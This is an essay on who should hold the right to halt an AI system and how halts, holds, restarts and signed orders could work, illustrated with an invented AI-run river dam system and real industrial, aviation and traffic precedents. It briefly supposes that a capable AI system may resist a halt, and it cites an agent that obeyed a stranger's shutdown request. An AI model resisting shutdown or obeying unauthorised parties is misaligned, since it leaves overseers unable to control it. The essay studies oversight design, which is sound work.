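Standing is what a person can make happen by objecting. Under current law, the four regional stewards and two community representatives on the invented river could do little more than complain to the regulator. The argument for letting some of them stop an AI system is roughly that people who live with the system often notice its harms first and also suffer them. If they can only give advice, whoever runs the system can ignore it.

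All three premises are plausible, but they aren't quite enough. The conclusion also depends on the person with the stop right speaking for the people affected, and on a halt in one place not doing worse damage in another.

### Seeing a harm and suffering it

Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for the question of whose knowledge counts in a decision to stop. Firefighters in San Francisco had a good claim to this standing. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that their department repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones and affecting responses. A firefighter can see that a car is in the way of a hose, while the company's remote staff may see only that it has stopped safely.

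But people who see a harm may not know what caused it, or whether a halt would help. Suppose the Delta's fishers taste salt in the channels because too little fresh water is coming down the river. If their representative orders a dam's gates shut, the channels will get saltier. Taking the whole AI system offline might help, but only if the operator's staff then release more water by hand.

Local people have only partial knowledge of the river, but so does everyone else. The developer's engineers know how the model plans releases but have never tasted the water in the channels. This is a reason to match each holder's right to what that holder can observe, not to exclude local people. Requiring them to persuade other holders first wouldn't solve the problem either, because a threshold rule can block a halt by the only two people in a position to notice a danger.

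People who may suffer a harm have a claim even if they have no special knowledge of the harm. But their neighbours may have the same claim. If the risk of a flood entitles the Plain to stop a release from the Uplands reservoir, the risk to the villages on the reservoir's shore entitles the Uplands to have the release continue. Both regions have a strong case against an operator who stands to lose only money, but being at risk doesn't establish which region should prevail.

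A local halt can also spread. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the whole country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no force (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Passengers in those cities are probably safer if the fault lay in software that all the cars share, but if it was specific to California's freeways, they lost a service with no safety benefit.

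These are good reasons to keep a local halt small and short. They are weaker reasons to refuse one altogether, because a halt by the operator can harm other regions in the same way, and hardly anyone concludes that the operator should have no right to stop the system.

### Advice that nobody has to take

The 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery is strong evidence that people in charge can ignore good advice. According to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, federal investigators found that the company's own safety experts had recommended action against corrosion in five reports, and plant managers hadn't carried it out. The pipe failed exactly where the experts had predicted. State rules at the time didn't require managers to act on the reports. People in charge may well be even less likely to act on advice from a fishing village than on advice from their own experts.

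Creating a formal body to give the advice doesn't necessarily help. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that a company that sets up its own oversight board still controls the board's remit and how long it lasts.

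*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, repeats a story about a council meeting in Texas. At eleven at night, in a nearly empty chamber, a woman asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in. The mayor told her she was already doing so, and she asked whether it was "with any power."

Advice does sometimes influence law. When deepfake investment scams flooded Taiwan in 2024, the government recruited 447 citizens by a text-message lottery to discuss what platforms should do. Many initially favoured compulsory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the tradeoffs. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Stanger reports that the government wrote these concerns into law within months.

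However, Taiwan's ministry had asked for the advice and had months to use it. A steward who phones an unwilling operator about tonight's release has neither advantage. The third premise is therefore strongest when the operator has a reason not to listen and the harm is imminent. Even then, it shows only that advice alone is not enough, and there are other powers between giving advice and stopping the whole system.

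### Four strengths of standing

| Standing | What the holder can make happen | What a mistake costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report | The operator receives a warning, and may have to answer it | Somebody's time | The operator ignores the warning |
| To trigger a review | Someone independent examines the system by a deadline while it keeps running | Experts' time | The harm arrives before the review ends |
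| To halt locally for a limited time | The system stops in one area, and the order expires unless someone extends it | Disruption there, and perhaps next door | The order expires before the danger passes |
| To halt everywhere | The whole system stops | Disruption for everyone who depends on it | One holder's error or threat reaches every region |

Only the last two are stop rights. A sensible rule would give each person the weakest standing that still works in the time available. If a review takes a day and the harm takes a week, the right to a review is enough. But water takes only four hours to travel from the Uplands dam to the Gorge, so people there would need a stronger right, because the review would end after the flood had reached them.

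Speed matters, but the strongest rights also give their holders the most to bargain with. If the Uplands wants a new road, a steward who can only demand a review has little to threaten the Plain's farmers with.

### How a refinery grades the right

California's refinery rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations and in force since October 2017, separates the right to refuse a dangerous task from the authority to order a shutdown. Any employee of the refinery or its contractors can refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. They can also recommend a full or partial shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit makes the decision.

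A worker can stop their own work without anyone's agreement, but has to persuade someone to stop everyone else's. This division seems reasonable in a plant where shutting equipment down in the wrong order can cause an explosion.

The rule also lets employees report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within thirty days. The employer must also record every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down. But the stop-work clause doesn't require the operator to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

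Formal safety teams get a stronger right. An employer who rejects a team's recommendation must show in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, or that the recommendation is infeasible or unrelated to process safety. Cost alone doesn't make a recommendation infeasible. Team members can then comment on the rejection. If this rule had applied before 2012, Chevron's managers would have found it much harder to ignore five reports. They would still have made the final decision, because the employer has ultimate authority, according to a Cal/OSHA (2017) presentation.

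How much weight employers must give workers' input is still in dispute. One industry-side lawyer claimed that refiners only had to let workers review and comment on proposals, according to the steelworkers' union page *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers*. The Western States Petroleum Association sued over the rule in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement the state agreed to propose changes.

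The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) leaves the stop-work clause unchanged but changes who can speak for workers. Currently, a union may choose the employees who take part in safety planning. Under the proposal, these employees would have to be on-site and qualified for the task, and the employer would write the plan for how to select them in consultation with workers. An employer would meet the duty to involve workers by giving advance notice and considering what they said. The proposal explicitly does not require the employer to accept their recommendations.

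The state held a hearing on the changes in January 2026 but had listed no effective date by July. A rival bill, SB 966, would have written the 2017 wording into statute. The union told the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement that the changes would severely weaken the protections (*Refinery and chemical plants*, 2026). According to LAist, the oil industry replied that the bill would override the settlement, and the governor's finance department objected to its cost and the risk of more litigation. The bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on August 31, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

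The two sides spent years fighting over who picks the representatives and who has to heed them, while the power to shut down a unit stayed the same. The river's regions should expect a similar fight. The refinery rule is also a precedent only for workers. Its stop-work clause gives no power to residents, although 15,000 of them in Richmond sought medical attention after the fire, by the union's count.

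### Fire crews and driverless cars

Since July 1, 2026, California's emergency officials have had something very close to a local, time-limited right to stop an AI system. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder message a driverless-car company to order its cars to leave or avoid a named place. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. The message must state how long the order lasts, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official may extend that time.

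Officials can also phone the company, which must answer within thirty seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

A company must obey an emergency order to its cars even if nobody there agrees that there is an emergency. If its cars ignore the order, the company may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In October, the state added a penalty for companies whose cars block first responders for more than thirty minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

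This is a stronger local power than Perez found in any of his forty documents, which did not include vehicle codes. The companies can tolerate it because an emergency must be sudden and demand immediate action, and the order covers one place for a stated time. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that after complaints that an early draft went beyond the statute, the department rewrote it to tie the order to the period the official sets.

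The order also tells cars to leave, which is better than telling them to stop, since a stopped car may be what is blocking the fire engine. A car can easily wait safely around the corner, but water on the invented river has nowhere safe to go, so a steward's order to clear the Plain would only move the problem to somebody else.

The law lets public officials send the message as part of their ordinary jobs but doesn't let residents send it, so it is a good precedent for regional stewards but not for community representatives. It is too new for us to know how often officials will use it wrongly.

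### Indigenous consent

The best-known claim that a community can refuse a project rests on the right of Indigenous peoples to free, prior and informed consent, meaning consent given without coercion, before the decision, and with the relevant facts. Under Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects that affect their lands or resources. The article specifically mentions projects that use water.

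People disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. Some say it doesn't, because the phrase describes an aim, which a state can pursue honestly without achieving, and because other citizens also have interests in a dam or a power line. Others reply that consent means little if the state can go ahead without it. Article 10 supports them in the case of relocation, which it forbids without the consent of the people being moved.

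Courts and officials have mostly ended up between these positions. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state must obtain consent, not merely consult, for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration gives no general veto, but that a significant direct impact creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent. Canada's Supreme Court gave Indigenous peoples less in 2017, holding that the constitutional duty to consult guarantees a process but not a particular result.

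The middle position fits the river fairly well because it makes a community's power depend on how badly the project could hurt it. But even the strongest version concerns approval beforehand, so it supports a veto much more clearly than a halt. It also rests on Indigenous peoples' self-determination and their ties to their land, so the Plain's irrigating farmers can't invoke it. If the Delta's fishing villages were Indigenous, they would have a strong claim to refuse before the operator handed the dams to an AI system, but they would need a further argument for stopping the system once it was running.

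### One ethics board where there were many

In American medical research, by contrast, local bodies lost power. An institutional review board must approve research on people before it starts, and can suspend it if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Before this change, a study at forty hospitals typically needed forty approvals.

Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. One board rejected the study as too risky, while another exempted it from review. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

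The National Institutes of Health began requiring a single review board for most multi-site studies it funds in 2018, and a wider federal rule followed in 2020. Earlier evidence had suggested this would save time. In 2010, Todd Wagner and colleagues found that sites using the National Cancer Institute's central board got through initial review about a month faster. Negotiating who will do what uses up some of the time saved, and whether participants are any less safe is much harder to measure than the length of a review.

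In effect, most local boards lost their veto over research at their site and kept only a right to report. An institution can still tell the central board about local laws and patients, run its own review for its own purposes, or decline to take part, but its review no longer counts under the federal rule. The rule makes an exception where other law, specifically including tribal law, requires more than one review, so the local bodies that kept their power were those with their own legal basis.

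The case against the old system was strong because its forty boards were mostly reading the same documents. The river's four stewards watch different stretches of water. But if they all relied on the operator's gauges and forecasts, they would mostly be reviewing the same information, as the boards did, and a single reviewer could do that faster.

### What recent proposals offer

None of the prominent proposals from 2025 and 2026 seems to give a community an enforceable right to stop an AI system that someone else runs. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* aims to offer all stakeholders "a seat at the table", which is a right to take part. Perez would give emergency powers to a public agency.

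Stanger comes closest, with a plan for small AI systems that local stewards would run for their own communities. The idea draws on work by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. For example, a county historical society might keep a system trained on a century of local records. The system would retire after three years unless the society's board voted to renew its charter. A public library's board could retire its own system when needed.

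This would give a community real control, since the system ends unless the community renews it. But that control covers only the community's own system. Stanger describes no legal means of enforcing a stop against an unwilling operator, and the Delta can't decline to renew a system that belongs to the people who run the dams. Her plan would also cost roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years for a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions, or about $10 million per institution.

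### Choosing, informing and paying representatives

A community's representative may not speak for everyone in it. The Plain's irrigating farmers elected theirs, but people in the Plain's towns had no vote, and they may want the reservoirs kept low when the farmers want them full. The Delta's fishing villages chose theirs by custom, which can carry more local trust than an election but may leave out newcomers. A lottery like Taiwan's produces a group that resembles the population. This works well for deciding what the stop rules should be, but poorly for finding someone who will answer urgent calls at any hour.

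No method fixes this entirely, and regional governments don't represent everyone either. A practical response is to let each representative speak only for their own constituency. The farmers' representative would speak for irrigators, and nobody would treat their silence as agreement from everyone on the Plain.

The operator shouldn't choose or dismiss the people who have the right to stop its AI system. California's proposed requirement that refinery representatives be on-site and qualified is sensible, since a shutdown needs someone who knows the plant, but it becomes dangerous if the employer decides who is qualified. On the river, the regulator could set a short training course and let each community pick anyone who passes.

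Whoever chose a representative should also be able to remove them, and fixed terms would let communities replace a representative without a dispute. If the operator suspects bribery, it could ask the regulator to suspend the representative while a deputy takes over. Without these safeguards, someone could easily silence the Delta by making an accusation on the night of a storm.

Representatives need the same information as the operator. The refinery rule gives employees and their representatives access to safety documents, even ones that may contain trade secrets, though the employer may require a confidentiality agreement. The river's representatives would need the gauge readings, forecasts and planned releases, and a few instruments of their own. Any confidentiality agreement should let them warn people about immediate danger.

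Unless stewards and community representatives are paid, only people with spare time and money can serve, which probably rules out most fishers. But if the operator pays them at its own discretion, it can punish a halt by cutting the budget. A levy on water users, fixed in law and paid through the regulator, would avoid both problems, provided that nobody earned more or less for ordering a stop.

### What the river's holders could justify

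A case could be made for giving everyone who lives along the hypothetical river the right to report a danger and get an answer. The refinery rule allows thirty days for an answer, which may be soon enough for a slowly corroding pipe, but residents who report a rising river need one within the hour.

All six local holders could justify a right to trigger a review. For the fishers, this may be more useful than a right to stop the system, because a halt can't make the operator release more water. A reviewer can, and usually has time to check the channels first because salt tends to build up over days.

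The regional stewards have a good case for a short local halt, because a flood can arrive before a review is finished. A steward could stop releases at dams in their own region for a few hours. Stopping a release in a region upstream needs a tighter limit, because it puts that region at risk. For example, the Plain's steward might be allowed to stop an Uplands release for two hours, but only while the Uplands reservoir is below a level the regions agreed on in advance. Any longer halt would need someone else's review.

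The two community representatives shouldn't automatically get the same right. The Delta's representative could justify an hour's halt at the Delta dam when boats are out, because the fishing villages know where their boats are and the steward may not. The farmers' representative has a weaker case, because that person mostly sees what the Plain's steward sees and has an obvious interest in bargaining over water.

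None of the six could justify stopping the whole system alone, since that would switch it off in regions they know little about, but two stewards from different regions could justify it together. If the AI system itself has gone wrong, the signs should usually appear in more than one region, so requiring a second steward would delay the halt much less than it would for a danger visible only in the Delta.

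## Should a stop order always win, and who may restart the system?

A stop order should usually override an order to continue, because people can restart a system they halted by mistake but may not be able to undo the damage from one they left running. This reasoning fails when halting the system is itself dangerous, so the people who hold the right to stop it need to agree in advance on how it stops and which few functions must keep running after a stop order. Restarting needs a separate rule, because someone who was right to halt a system may not know whether anyone has fixed the problem.

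### The case for letting the stop win

In the invented river example, suppose the developer wants to stop the AI system because of a strange reading, and the operator wants it to continue. Engineers can check the reading in two hours, and running the dams by hand costs $100,000 an hour, so stopping for the check costs $200,000. If the developer is right, continuing will cause a $50 million flood. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the developer has more than a 0.4 percent chance of being right, so the operator can have good reason to accept the halt even when almost certain that nothing is wrong.

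Older technologies often follow this rule. Perez quotes the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, under which a stop "shall override all other functions". He also describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. Staff warned drivers of an obstruction with detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

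But a stopped train was a danger to the train behind it. Its guard had to walk at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line, laying more detonators, unless he reached a signal box first.

The calculation for the river also changes if halting adds a danger. Suppose that stopping a release during a storm carries a 1 percent chance of destroying the Uplands dam, a $2 billion loss that restarting the AI system couldn't undo. This adds $20 million to the expected cost of the halt, so the developer would now need about a 40 percent chance of being right.

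### When the halt is the dangerous part

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order to avoid a leak or an explosion, and US law allows for this even in an emergency. According to Perez, when a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, it must let the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner" and can't send away the workers needed to do that.

A system can also look safely stopped when it isn't. At Lac-Mégantic, a parked oil train ran away after firefighters shut off a burning locomotive. The engineer had set seven hand brakes, though the railway's rules required at least nine. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* concludes that holding the train with hand brakes alone would have taken at least 17, and possibly as many as 26. The engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives'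 air brakes still on, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough.

After the fire, the railway couldn't reach anyone with the right experience, so it sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and left. The air pressure then fell by about one pound per square inch each minute, too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes on the cars. The locomotives stayed on the rails during the derailment and came to rest on a slope beyond the town centre. About an hour and a half later, some of them rolled back towards it, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

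A test of a safe state has to switch off everything that the halt will switch off. To find out whether staff can run the dams by hand, the river's operator should have them practise without the AI system's forecasts. Someone also has to keep checking after the halt, because a reservoir can fill, or a brake can leak, without anyone noticing.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that cities test a fallback for each automated system before they start using the system. If somebody halts a traffic-light controller, for example, the lights switch to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. In a simulation, this approach cut the median wait for pedestrians from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6 seconds to the average delay for vehicles. Mushkani also simulated power cuts, where the fallback was much fairer to people with medical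 or accessibility needs. However, the original controller in that test was designed to put those people at a disadvantage, and all the data were synthetic.

The river could have a similar fallback in which each dam releases as much water as flows into its reservoir. This would keep the reservoirs at their current levels and give everyone downstream roughly the flow they would have had without the dams. But the dams would no longer hold back storm water or release stored water in a drought, so the fallback would suit a halt of hours better than one of weeks. Whoever ordered the halt would get this fallback rather than a choice of gate positions, so the stewards of the Plain and the Gorge would have less to fight over.

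### Stopping in stages

Engineers sort machine stops into three categories, set out in the international standard IEC 60204-1.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | A rough equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Someone cuts off the model and its program at once |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop and then loses power | The system's work is wound up, and then it goes offline |
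| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The system stays on but can't act |

A category 0 stop is the obvious choice when a machine is pulling somebody in. It works less well for an AI agent, because cutting off the model doesn't cancel commands it has already sent, such as the one that opened the Gorge dam's gates for six hours in the earlier example.

A graded halt would deal with this in four stages:

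1. Freeze new tasks. The AI system plans no more releases.
2. Withdraw its tools. The program that operates the gates stops accepting the model's commands.
3. Finish or reverse pending work. Staff cancel the six-hour opening and bring the gates to the fallback setting.
4. Shut down. The model and its program go offline.

The order of the middle stages depends on why people want the halt. If the system is only due for maintenance, it can finish its own work before it loses its tools. If they suspect it is sending dangerous commands, they should withdraw the tools first and leave the pending work to staff. Freezing new tasks and withdrawing tools might take only seconds, so the operator could do both immediately and then handle the rest more carefully.

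Perez defines a soft stop as removing an agent's permissions or access to tools, and a hard stop as revoking its identity and authorisations. A soft stop is often easier to undo, and it lets investigators examine the model while it is still running. But many agents now in use have no way to roll back their actions, and reversing a completed share sale, for example, is slow and expensive. A sufficiently capable AI system may also resist a halt, so every stage should rely on controls that the system can't change.

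### Two orders and thirty-six seconds

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but their TCAS instruction was to climb. One crew member pointed out the "climb" instruction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down.

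They kept descending. The Boeing's crew was descending too, as its TCAS had instructed. The planes collided 36 seconds after that instruction, killing all 71 people on the two planes, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

The controller's order might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions would probably have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Boeing's crew told the controller about their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, too late to work out whether the controller or TCAS had priority.

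According to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). Pilots can still forget this under pressure. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* examines a near collision between a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet over Switzerland in June 2011. According to a summary of the findings on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew followed TCAS at first but then switched to the controller's instructions. The planes came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

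The river's holders could adopt a ranking much like Eurocontrol's, with a few physical limits at the top. If the Uplands reservoir rose high enough to endanger its dam, water would keep flowing out whatever anyone had ordered. Below that level, a valid stop order would override an order to continue. In the earlier storm, the regulator would therefore prevail if the reservoir was above the limit, and the Plain's steward would prevail if it was below.

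Either way, the AI system could be off, because staff can keep a gate open by hand. The limit protects the release of water and gives nobody a right to keep the software running. The regions would disagree about where to set the limit, but they could debate it in a dry month. Staff would need to practise the ranking often enough to follow it at night while two people shout conflicting orders at them.

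### A lock for every worker

After you press a machine's stop button, a colleague can still restart it while your arm is inside. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a US federal standard for people who service machinery, therefore doesn't count a push button as a way to isolate a machine from its energy supply. Workers must shut the machine down in an orderly way, cut off its energy with a device such as a circuit breaker or valve, and lock that device in the safe position. Each lock must identify the worker who put it there.

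The workers must then make any energy still stored in the machine safe and check that the machine is isolated. If energy could build up again, they must keep checking until the work is finished or the danger has gone. A similar rule would have been appropriate for the parked train at Lac-Mégantic.

When several people service the same machine, each must attach a personal lock to a shared device or lockbox, as *Never Bypass Lockout/Tagout During Repairs* explains. According to J. J. Keller's *Group lockout*, this arrangement must protect each of them as well as a separate lock would. The box typically contains the keys to the machine's own locks, and nobody can open it until the last personal lock comes off. Workers who finish early remove their own locks, but they can't restart the machine while anyone else is still working on it, even if they are the majority.

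Normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. But workers sometimes go home and forget to remove their locks, so the standard lets an employer do it under a procedure written in advance. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2018), the employer must first verify that the worker isn't on site and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before starting work there again.

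Some employers can use warning tags instead of locks, but OSHA cautions that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". A hold on an AI system would be no better than a tag if it were only a log entry that the system's software never checked.

A regional steward has different incentives from a worker with a padlock. The worker risks an arm if the lock comes off too early and usually wants the machine back once the job is done. The Uplands steward might be in no danger and willing to keep a hold in place until somebody paid for a road. River holds therefore need an expiry time, which padlocks don't have. Mushkani would limit an engineer's pause to four hours, a city official's to 72 hours and a civic board's to 30 days.

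### The same rule for software

A hold on the river's AI system could be a short record of who issued it, what it covers, why, when it began and when it expires. US shipyards already keep a similar record. A federal rule reproduced on FindLaw requires a coordinator to keep a continuous log of each lock, including the equipment, the names of the workers who applied and removed the lock, and the date it went on.

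The software would then follow these steps:

1. When a stop order arrives, check who sent it and whether that person may halt what it covers.
2. Add any parts that can't run safely without the halted part. A hold on rain forecasts, for example, would also cover the part that sets gates using those forecasts.
3. Bring everything covered to its safe state, record the hold, and tell the issuer and everyone affected.
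4. Before any part runs, look for active holds that cover it. If there is even one, keep the part halted.
5. When a holder releases a hold, an arbiter lifts it after a review, or it expires, end that hold and leave all the others alone.

Let S(H) be the set of parts that hold H covers. Part x may run at time t only if no hold H active at t has x in S(H). One such hold is enough to keep x from running, so the software doesn't need to decide whose hold matters more.

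Now suppose the developer has changed the river's AI system so that it can leave out individual dams, whose gates staff then set by hand. Each region has one dam. At 8 a.m. the Gorge's steward finds a stuck gauge and places a hold on the Gorge dam. At 9 a.m. the regulator places a hold on the Uplands and Gorge dams to check a software update. At 10 a.m. the operator notices that the data link to the three lower dams is losing commands, and places a hold on all three.

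| Time | Event | Uplands | Gorge | Plain | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Steward's hold begins | May run | Steward | May run | May run |
| 9 a.m. | Regulator's hold begins | Regulator | Steward, regulator | May run | May run |
| 10 a.m. | Operator's hold begins | Regulator | Steward, regulator, operator | Operator | Operator |
| Noon | Steward releases hold | Regulator | Regulator, operator | Operator | Operator |
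| 3 p.m. | Operator releases hold | Regulator | Regulator | May run | May run |
| 8 p.m. | Regulator's hold expires | May run | May run | May run | May run |

At noon the steward has seen that the new gauge works, but the AI system still can't control the Gorge dam. If the software had stored only a single on/off setting for each dam, the steward's release would have switched the Gorge back on before anyone had checked the update and while the link was still losing commands.

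The regulator's hold expires at 8 p.m., perhaps while an inspector is still reading the code. Expiry should only allow a restart, so that a missed deadline doesn't start the system automatically. A warning an hour earlier would give the inspector time to ask for an extension.

### What a restart should require

The absence of holds is weak evidence that a system is safe, since they may all have expired. Aviation regulators have required more than that before letting grounded aircraft fly again. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause of its two crashes, but required changes to every aircraft before it could return to service. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and let airlines fly it again only after they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

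Perez points out that neither grounding had a fixed end date or had to last until the accident investigation was complete. He finds no comparable sequence in AI governance. The river's holders could follow the same approach as the groundings, halting on reasonable suspicion but restarting only with evidence that someone has dealt with the danger.

The operator could order a restart, because it is responsible for running the dams. It could do so only if no hold was active on the part and it had addressed the recorded reason for each hold that had ended. If the reason was a fault in the AI system, someone who hadn't made the repair should check the repair. The regulator could do this for the whole system, and a regional steward for a local gauge. A hold that the Delta's representative placed because boats were out would need no engineering report once the boats were back.

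This gives a veto over restart only to holders with an active hold. If all nine holders had to agree, one who had never objected to the system could keep it off indefinitely.

It may be impossible to show what went wrong, because an AI system can send one bizarre command and then behave normally for a week, with no broken part to replace. Mushkani recommends that, before its first use, a system be tried in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but can't carry them out. The same method would help with a restart. For several days, the river's system could suggest gate settings while staff continued to set the gates. It could then control one dam, and later the rest. The system should also discard any commands left over from before the halt, because a release that was sensible on Monday might cause a flood on Thursday.

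### Proving who sent the order

None of this works if the system can't tell who is giving it orders. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes the AI agent that obeyed a stranger's shutdown request, suggests that such agents check a user's permanent account ID as well as the display name.

Digital signatures give stronger proof. Each holder has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can see. The holder's device uses the private key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the order, and the operator uses the public key to check it. If someone changes "Delta" to "Uplands", the check fails. The order should also contain the time and a number that the holder never reuses, or someone could save a genuine order and send it again next month.

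A signature proves which key signed the order, but someone may have stolen the key. A genuine steward may also have lost their key on the night of a flood. The river's operator could therefore accept a short local halt by telephone, after calling the steward back on a known number, and require a signature within the hour. Releasing a hold or restarting the system should always require a signature, because a forged release could restart something dangerous.

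Attackers may also target the shutdown equipment. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Holders of a stop right also need to know that their order has arrived. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. A steward who gets no reply might send the order again or drive out to the dam to close the gates.

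### Enforcing a threshold with signatures

Under a threshold rule, the system needs proof that k holders have given the same order. The simplest proof is k signatures on identical text. An order to halt the Gorge dam doesn't count toward the threshold for halting the Delta dam.

A threshold signature builds the count into the mathematics. For a two-of-nine rule, the setup begins with a secret signing key s and a random number a. Holder number i receives a share:

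f(i) = s + a × i

One share reveals nothing about s, because a could be anything. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.) But any two holders, i and j, have enough information to find the key:

s = (j × f(i) − i × f(j)) / (j − i)

The shares are points on a straight line, and two points are enough to draw it. A three-of-nine rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to draw, and higher thresholds use curves that take more.

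In a threshold signature, two holders each use their share of the signing key s to calculate part of a signature. The parts combine into one signature that the operator can check with a single public key. The holders never work out s itself, because either of them could then sign alone.

A threshold signature is useful for a simple device such as a gate controller, which would need to store only one public key. But many threshold signatures don't reveal which holders signed, and the hold record must include their names. With only nine holders, counting separate signatures is probably better.

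### Permission that runs out

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build the chips mentioned earlier, which run only while someone keeps renewing their licence. Each processor would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some essential operation. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. That party signs a licence that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the circuit stops when the allowance runs out.

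Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that would use the security features of existing chips. That version might take less than a year to introduce, but Petrie acknowledges that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

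Withholding a renewal works as a veto on the next period of operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how key stakeholders could approve or deny renewals based on current risks, legal status or compliance with safety rules. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys, so that a thief couldn't issue licences with one stolen key.

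If the river's AI system ran on such chips and each renewal needed eight of the nine holders, any two could stop it by refusing to sign. A two-of-nine stop rule also lets any two holders stop the system, but with renewals a holder's silence counts towards a stop instead of leaving the system running. Suppose licences last a day and each holder independently fails to sign 1 percent of the time because of illness or a bad connection. Requiring all nine signatures would stop the system about once every twelve days, and requiring eight about once every ten months.

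Longer licences reduce this problem. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection or even deliver new licences on a storage device. But a refusal might then take days to have any effect, too late to prevent tonight's release. When the allowance runs out, the chips stop abruptly, much as in a category 0 stop. The river's operator would need to begin a graded halt well before then, so that staff controlled the gates by the time the chips stopped.

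## How do existing procedures settle disputes over a halt?

Reviewing a halt can take less than a minute on a car assembly line and more than six months under European law. In most existing procedures, one person or authority can order a stop and somebody else checks whether it was right. They differ more in whether the system keeps running during that check and in what happens if nobody finishes it on time.

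### One country halts, the Commission decides

The EU AI Act has a procedure for disagreements between countries about a risky AI system. It begins with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale in its country. Under *Article 79*, as published by the European Commission, an authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it.

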